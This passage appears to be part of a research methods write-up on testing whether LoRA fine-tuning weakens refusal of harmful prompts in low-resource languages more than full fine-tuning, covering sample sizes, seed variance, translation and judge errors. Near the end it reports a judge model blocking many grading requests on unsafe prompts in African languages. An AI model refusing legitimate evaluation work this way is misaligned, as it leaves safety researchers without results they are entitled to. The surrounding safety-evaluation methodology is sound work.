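| Too little data | Methods fail about equally | Methods improve about equally | Little change |
| Poor comprehension | Methods fail about equally | Little improvement under any method | Little change |

Too low an adapter rank should be easiest to detect when the rare group makes up 1% or 5% of the data. At 50%, both groups have a similar influence on training, so a small adapter might fail on common prompts as often as on rare ones. The gap would then be small even if the adapter never reached the 90% target.

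The third and fourth explanations look the same until the rare group has plenty of examples. An ordinary comprehension test in each language would help separate them. The explanations can also overlap. LoRA could do better than full fine-tuning on rare prompts, as Feng and colleagues' results on simple solutions might suggest, so the statistical test should allow for a difference in either direction.

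With so many combinations, some differences will look significant by chance. The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, such as rank 8 against full fine-tuning with 5% rare data, and treat the others as exploratory.

### How many prompts the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard formula for planning such comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, the number of prompts is:

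n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

V is the variance that each prompt contributes. A refusal rate p has a variance of p(1 − p) per prompt, and the difference in gaps (LoRA's group gap minus that of full fine-tuning) combines four rates. Suppose that full fine-tuning gives refusal rates of 90% on common prompts and 60% on rare ones, and LoRA gives 90% and 55%. If the four rates come from separate sets of prompts, their variances add up:

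V = 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.2475 = 0.6675

Detecting the 5-point difference then takes about 2,100 prompts for each of the four rates. Aziz and colleagues had 572 harmful test prompts per language, which would be enough to detect only differences of about 9.6 points or more.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces these numbers. Some requests are easy for any model to refuse and others are hard, so comparing two models on the same request removes part of the noise. The saving depends on the correlation between the models' decisions:

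| Comparison | Prompts needed to detect 5 points | Smallest difference detectable with 572 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 2,100 | 9.6 points |
| Same prompts, correlation 0.5 | 1,050 | 6.8 points |
| Same prompts, correlation 0.7 | 630 | 5.2 points |

In this example, a correlation of 0.5 means the two models disagree on 9% of common prompts and about 25% of rare ones. The calculation assumes that any similarity between the common and rare versions of a request affects both models equally and cancels out.

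Translating the requests into more languages adds less information than writing the same number of new requests would. The 572 requests in six languages make 3,432 prompts, but a request that is hard to recognise as harmful in Khmer may also be hard to recognise in Sinhala. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat all versions of a question as one group. On a mathematics test translated into several languages, clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large.

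Sampling several answers to each prompt also makes smaller differences detectable. In an invented example with 198 questions, Miller shows that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, just to reduce noise. Lowering it can change the model's behaviour and make scores vary more between questions.

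Showing that LoRA is no worse takes slightly more data than detecting a difference. The researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points either way, and show that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. With separate prompts and no true difference, this takes about 2,300 prompts per rate for the same 80% chance of success. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

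### Variation between training runs

Testing on more prompts can't remove the differences between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to tune two small models on ordinary instructions, repeating each run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, models trained identically except for the seed complied with 73 to 82% of harmful requests. With only one run per method, a 5-point difference between methods could easily arise by chance.

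If s is the standard deviation of the group gap between runs of the same method, and K is the number of runs per method, the variance of the estimated difference in gaps is roughly:

V/n + 2s²/K

The first term shrinks with more prompts, but the second shrinks only with more runs. If s is 3 points, five runs per method can't reliably detect a difference below about 5.3 points, even with unlimited prompts. Ten runs lower this limit to 3.8 points and 15 runs to 3.1. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, about 2,400 prompts would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. The number needed is probably lower, because averaging over runs also removes some of the noise in each prompt's score.

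The value of 3 points is a guess, and a pilot study should measure it. Refusal rates on common and rare prompts may rise and fall together between runs, which would make the gap more stable than either rate. Measuring over-refusal may take more runs than measuring refusal of harmful prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for several versions of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but over-refusal on one standard test differed by up to 8 points.

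### Garbled answers, translations and judges

A model may fail to give harmful help only because it writes the language badly. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) call this "incidental non-assistance" in *AFRIGUARD* and often found it in ten African languages. Their language-model judge scored the linguistic quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at 8.4 out of 100 in these languages and 74.1 in English.

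When Azime and colleagues fully fine-tuned models on their safety data, some accidental failures became proper refusals. A score that treated the two as equal would have missed this improvement. The experiment should therefore sort answers into at least three categories: clear refusals, harmful help, and answers that do neither. If LoRA produces fewer refusals than full fine-tuning but no more harmful help, the difference may be in writing ability.

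Translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless or meaningless one. Aziz and colleagues checked their prompts by translating them back into English and comparing the meaning automatically. Similarity to the original harmful prompts was lowest in Khmer, at 88 out of 100, and ranged from 91 to 95 in the other low-resource languages. They caution that this method doesn't show whether a translation sounds natural or whether the request seems equally harmful in another culture.

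Both models are tested on the same prompts, so translation errors shouldn't favour either tuning method, but they can make a real difference look smaller. If a tenth of the rare prompts lose their harmful meaning and neither model refuses them, a 5-point difference shrinks to 4.5. Native speakers should therefore check the prompts before testing. For *AFRIGUARD*, three speakers of each language labelled every prompt as safe or unsafe, and reviewers checked that translation hadn't changed its intent.

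Automated judges make mistakes as well. Aziz and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 600 answers in low-resource languages:

| | Judge: refusal | Judge: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human: refusal | 114 | 13 |
| Human: not a refusal | 32 | 441 |

The judge agreed with people 92.5% of the time. It recognised 89.8% of real refusals, missing 13, and wrongly counted 6.8% of other answers (32) as refusals. If these error rates applied to all four groups of answers in the experiment, a true 5-point difference would appear as 4.15 points (5 × (0.898 − 0.068)). Measuring each rate would then take about 3,600 separate prompts instead of 2,100.

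The judge's accuracy also varied by language, from 88% agreement in Burmese to 97% in Swahili, which could distort the group gap for either tuning method. Much of the distortion would cancel out in the difference between the two methods' gaps if both methods produce similar kinds of answers, but it may not if one produces more garbled Burmese than the other.

Some judge models do not grade every answer. Azime and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 36.3% of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages and 5.2% on their English versions, while GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about 0.1% of each. Leaving out blocked judgements could remove the most harmful rare prompts from the comparison. It would be better to use a judge that rarely blocks judgements and to have native speakers label a random sample of answers for every method and language, without knowing which method produced each answer.

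### Listing the prompts on which the methods disagree

Refusal rates show how many rare prompts LoRA fails on, but not which ones. To find them, researchers could adapt the method from the pruning study by Hooker and colleagues, which listed images for which the most common prediction changed after pruning. They would do an odd number of runs with each tuning method, to avoid ties, and list the prompts that most fully fine-tuned runs refuse but most LoRA runs don't, or the reverse.

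Some prompts would appear on this list by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 5 to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance when the same model answered them again, even at temperature zero, though the judge caused some of this switching. Rare prompts are especially likely to switch if their refusal rate is near 50%, so they could be over-represented on the list even if LoRA had no effect.

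A null comparison shows how much disagreement to expect by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one, testing two samples of the same model to see what result its method gives when nothing has changed. Researchers could compare seven fully fine-tuned runs with seven other fully fine-tuned runs, then compare seven LoRA runs with seven fully fine-tuned ones. The groups need to be the same size because majorities become more stable as runs are added.

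Suppose the test has 2,000 common and 2,000 rare harmful prompts, with these invented results:

| Comparison | Common prompts listed | Rare prompts listed | Rare prompts refused only by the first set | Rare prompts refused only by the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full against full | 30 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Full against LoRA | 40 | 200 | 150 | 50 |

Rare prompts make up 83% of both lists, so their large share alone is not evidence against LoRA. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. Full fine-tuning refuses 150 rare prompts that LoRA answers, while LoRA refuses only 50 that full fine-tuning answers. LoRA therefore refuses 100 fewer rare prompts, which is 5% of all rare prompts. If the disagreements on common prompts split evenly, the gaps for the two majorities differ by 5 points.

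Fluent speakers could then read the listed prompts and answers. Many of the prompts might be bad translations, borderline requests or cases the judge scored wrongly, like the mislabelled and ambiguous images in the pruning study. If the list instead contains clear requests for dangerous help, written in a dialect the model handles well, the case against LoRA would be much stronger. Repeating the procedure with harmless prompts would show whether a model tuned with either method refuses ordinary requests from the rare group more often.
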